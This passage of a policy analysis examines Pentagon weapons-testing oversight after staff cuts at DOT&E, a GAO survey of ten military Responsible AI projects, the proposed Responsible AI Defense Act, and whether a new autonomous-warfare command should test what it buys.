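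GAO's audit, published on 30 June 2026, found that the office's oversight list fell from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Part of that fall is harmless, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or ended. In other cases the office decided that it no longer needed to oversee a programme, and it has more reason to decide this now that it has half the staff.

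The list also included only 15 of roughly 110 active efforts in the fast-track middle tier of acquisition. DOT&E had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programmes. Its staff warned GAO that the services could use the rapid routes to avoid legally required operational and live-fire tests. They also said they now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields, and that the office lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes jamming.

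GAO concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls", but it did not identify any that had. This is only mildly reassuring, because the office that lost staff is the one most likely to find such a case.

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That trade makes sense when acquisition risk means money wasted on a design that fails, but less sense for testing, because a fault that testers miss is still in the weapon when forces use it.

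The department has not studied the effects of its wider staff cuts either. It eliminated about 78,000 civilian positions in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and GAO found that it had no plan to review the consequences (Noury, 2026, *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*). GAO can only recommend changes, and in March 2026 the White House budget director reminded agencies that GAO's views are "not binding".

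### Outdated testing policy

Some of the rules that test staff work under are also out of date, so more staff would not fix everything. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compared the Pentagon's test policies with how leading companies develop complex products. GAO looked for four practices: involving testers early, testing in repeated rounds, collecting users' opinions throughout, and using "digital twins and threads". A digital twin is a computer model that engineers keep matched to the real system, and a digital thread is a linked record of its design and test data.

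The policies for urgent needs and for software contained some of this. According to *Weapon Systems Testing* (Oakley, 2026), a symposium paper from the same audit, the policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most spending on weapons, largely lacked it.

For the example munition, early involvement would mean a tester was present when the army wrote the operating envelope. Before the contractor had trained the first classifier, the tester could ask how anyone would demonstrate performance in low sun. The army needs to know after each monthly update which version of the classifier flew on which day, and a digital thread would show this.

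The comparison with companies is limited because few of them sell products that an opponent is trying to defeat. Early involvement can also weaken independence, because a tester who has spent two years improving the munition may be reluctant to fail it. The army can involve testers early and still keep its final judgment independent if different people judge the final trial.

MeriTalk reported that the Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Army accepted all three recommendations addressed to it, but the defense secretary's office only partly accepted its three, according to Breaking Defense's *To field weapons quicker, Pentagon should improve testing and evaluation process* (2025).

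### GAO's review of ten AI projects

GAO's report of 14 October 2026, requested by a Senate committee, examined how the department applies "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. The approach is based on the department's five ethical principles for AI, six "tenets" in a 2021 memorandum, and the 64 lines of effort in the 2022 pathway that DoDD 3000.09 cites.

GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI project each: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, two intelligence agencies, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, Special Operations Command and Cyber Command, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The projects included automatic target recognition, which is what the example munition's classifier does, and agentic AI, which is software that carries out multi-step tasks by itself. Others processed surveillance data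 or supported tactical decisions, so not all ten were weapons.

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) gives these answers:

| Subject | Answers |
|---|---|
| Operational risks | Six offices had identified some; four had not |
| The project's requirements | Four respondents said that none matched the Responsible AI tenets |
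| Continuous monitoring after deployment | Seven expected it; three did not know |
| Oversight bodies | Nine components had set them up in guidance, or begun to |
| Oversight activities | Seven components had taken steps to set them up in guidance |

The six offices that reported risks may have been the most careful, because anyone who tests a target recogniser properly will find some. The other four may have safe or very new projects, or may not have looked for risks.

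The answer about requirements is more worrying, because testers check AI against its design requirements. If those omit reliability or monitoring, a project could pass every test without anyone examining either. Still, these officials broke no binding rule. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memorandum and are "not a department instruction", according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. She also said that some projects were at an early stage, which may explain why three respondents did not know about monitoring. An autonomous weapon would need a monitoring regime to pass the second senior review, which takes place before fielding.

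GAO also found weaknesses in the offices that should help such projects. The Responsible AI Working Council, where the department's components discuss common problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, a gap that covered nearly all of the survey period. Officials from four components said they had difficulties during that gap that collaboration would have eased. As of April 2026, 29 of the pathway's 64 efforts were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

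The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and CDAO officials thought the division was unlikely to fill the rest during their office's reorganisation. GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a charter and address the division's staffing. The Pentagon agreed to do both but had done neither by 22 October, GAO told NPR.

The department's leaders may not regard this as urgent. In a January speech, Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly on military AI "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times that responsible AI should be seen as the same as operationally effective AI. He is mostly right about the munition's classifier, since confusing tractors with tanks wastes munitions as well as killing farmers. But responsibility and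 effectiveness can still conflict, for example when a commander about to lose a battle would accept more mistakes.

### What ten answers can support

GAO cautioned that its results do not generalise to the whole department, which had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026 and probably has more. Even if GAO had drawn the ten projects at random, three "don't know" answers would give a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 65% for the share of all projects with that answer. GAO also asked each component about one project, which gives Cyber Command the same weight as the Army, however many projects each has.

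Four officials said that their AI projects' requirements did not reflect the tenets, which is enough to refute the claim that all Pentagon AI projects have requirements that do. But ten answers are too few to show how the Pentagon usually builds AI weapons. The answers also came from people involved in the projects, who described their plans and paperwork. GAO did not measure how often the target recogniser was wrong, so an office could give ideal answers about a classifier that fails in haze.

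The survey ended five months before the department called for an "AI-first" force in its January 2026 AI strategy, so it is more useful as a baseline than as evidence of the strategy's effects. If GAO asked the same ten projects the same questions in 2027, the changes in their answers would be more informative than the first set.

### What outsiders cannot see

Readers outside the government once learned most of what they knew about weapons tests from DOT&E's annual reports, which the law requires the office to publish online. In 2026 the office moved the reports, including old ones that had been public for years, behind a login that requires a Defense Department identity card, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official said adversaries could use AI to compile detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports.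 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in a letter that August.

The official's concern is reasonable, but withdrawing old reports achieves little because the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, has put an archive of them online. The department could also leave out sensitive details and still publish the number of trials, who scored them and whether the weapon met its requirement. This information would help an outsider judge the evidence without revealing how to defeat the weapon.

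Secrecy also hampers people inside the government. Bot Mutiny reports that an Air Force respondent told GAO that companies' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. This could undermine a basic check on the munition, because the Pentagon's test manual forbids testing on training pictures, and testers cannot be sure they have complied if the contractor keeps those pictures secret. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were unavailable on classified systems, where a weapons programme is likely to keep its most important results.

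### What the Responsible AI Defense Act would change

U.S. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed are sponsoring the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), which would put the reviews and tests into law. The bill copies much of DoDD 3000.09 but changes who is responsible. In September, they and Senator Mark Warner also wrote that agencies seemed to be putting rapid adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

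| Subject | DoDD 3000.09 (2023) | The bill |
|---|---|---|
| First review | Three officials, before formal development | The under secretary for research and engineering, before prototyping or formal development |
| Second review | Three officials, before fielding | The same under secretary, who consults the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| How long approval lasts | Until a substantial change | Three years; "substantially similar" variants share it |
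| Tests | The services run them; DOT&E evaluates programmes on its list | DOT&E must ensure that every covered system passes through them |
| Supervised weapons that defend against sudden or massed attack | Exempt from senior review but not from testing | Exempt from both |
| Legal review before fielding | No waiver | The under secretary can waive an updated review during a conflict |

The bill's strongest change is to testing. DOT&E's duty would apply whatever the acquisition route and whether or not a programme was on its oversight list, so a fast-track munition could no longer avoid its scrutiny. The bill would also extend the rules to AI that is not part of a weapon and require the secretary to report to Congress every year until 2037. But DOT&E has lost half its staff and could not carry out this duty properly for hundreds of systems. The duty might also affect its independence, because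 a director who must "ensure" that a weapon is sufficiently robust would be partly responsible for a bad test result.

The bill is weaker than the directive elsewhere. It would replace three approving officials with one under secretary, to whom the CDAO already reports. Its second review lacks the directive's item on test results, so an official could complete that review without confirming that anyone had assessed the munition's reliability, unless DOT&E stepped in. The bill's exemption for supervised defensive weapons would probably cover a system like Patriot, whose failures in 2003 are among the best arguments for testing such weapons. The directive would still require those tests, but only while the department kept it in force.

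The bill would also exempt some weapons that no operator continuously monitors. The secretary would have to review the weapon, find it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, and notify the defence committees, any of which could object within 30 days. The example munition would not qualify on present evidence, because an operator who checks each dive prevents most of the classifier's mistakes.

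The bill adopts the phrase "sufficiently robust" but sets no numerical threshold for it. It would create a chartered working group to issue safety standards, which could include a threshold. The published text has no bill number and leaves the committee's name blank, so it is at the very start of the legislative process.

### Should the buyer also be the tester?

The Senate's plan for a robotic systems command with its own test authority would move responsibility in the opposite direction, because the same organisation could both buy an autonomous weapon and judge whether it worked. The plan was still a proposal in autumn 2026, but Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command may lead to a similar arrangement without it.

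Speed is the main argument for the arrangement. When the enemy brings out a new net, testers in the same building as the buyers can fly a new classifier within days, without waiting for another agency to schedule a range. The command's own troops would also have to use whatever it bought, so it has a reason to care about faults. In each service, the leaders who want the weapon already oversee the agency that tests it.

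The objection is that a command may not correct a mistake once it has committed itself. Suppose it orders 5,000 munitions in March, and in May its testers find that the classifier mistakes a non-target for a tank in one flight out of 100. The commander would have to announce that the order was a mistake, probably to the people who had praised how quickly it was placed. He might instead ask for another trial in better weather. The harm would also fall mostly on people outside the command, such as farmers, so concern for its own troops would not be enough to make the command correct the mistake.

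Congress could keep much of the speed by dividing the testing work. The command's testers could approve routine updates and any version in which an operator approves each dive. Before the munition was allowed to choose its own targets, DOT&E or another outside body would select the test sites, decide which flights counted and report the result to someone other than the buyer. This might happen anyway if both proposals became law as written, because the bill's testing requirement applies "regardless of the acquisition pathway" and has no exception for a new command.
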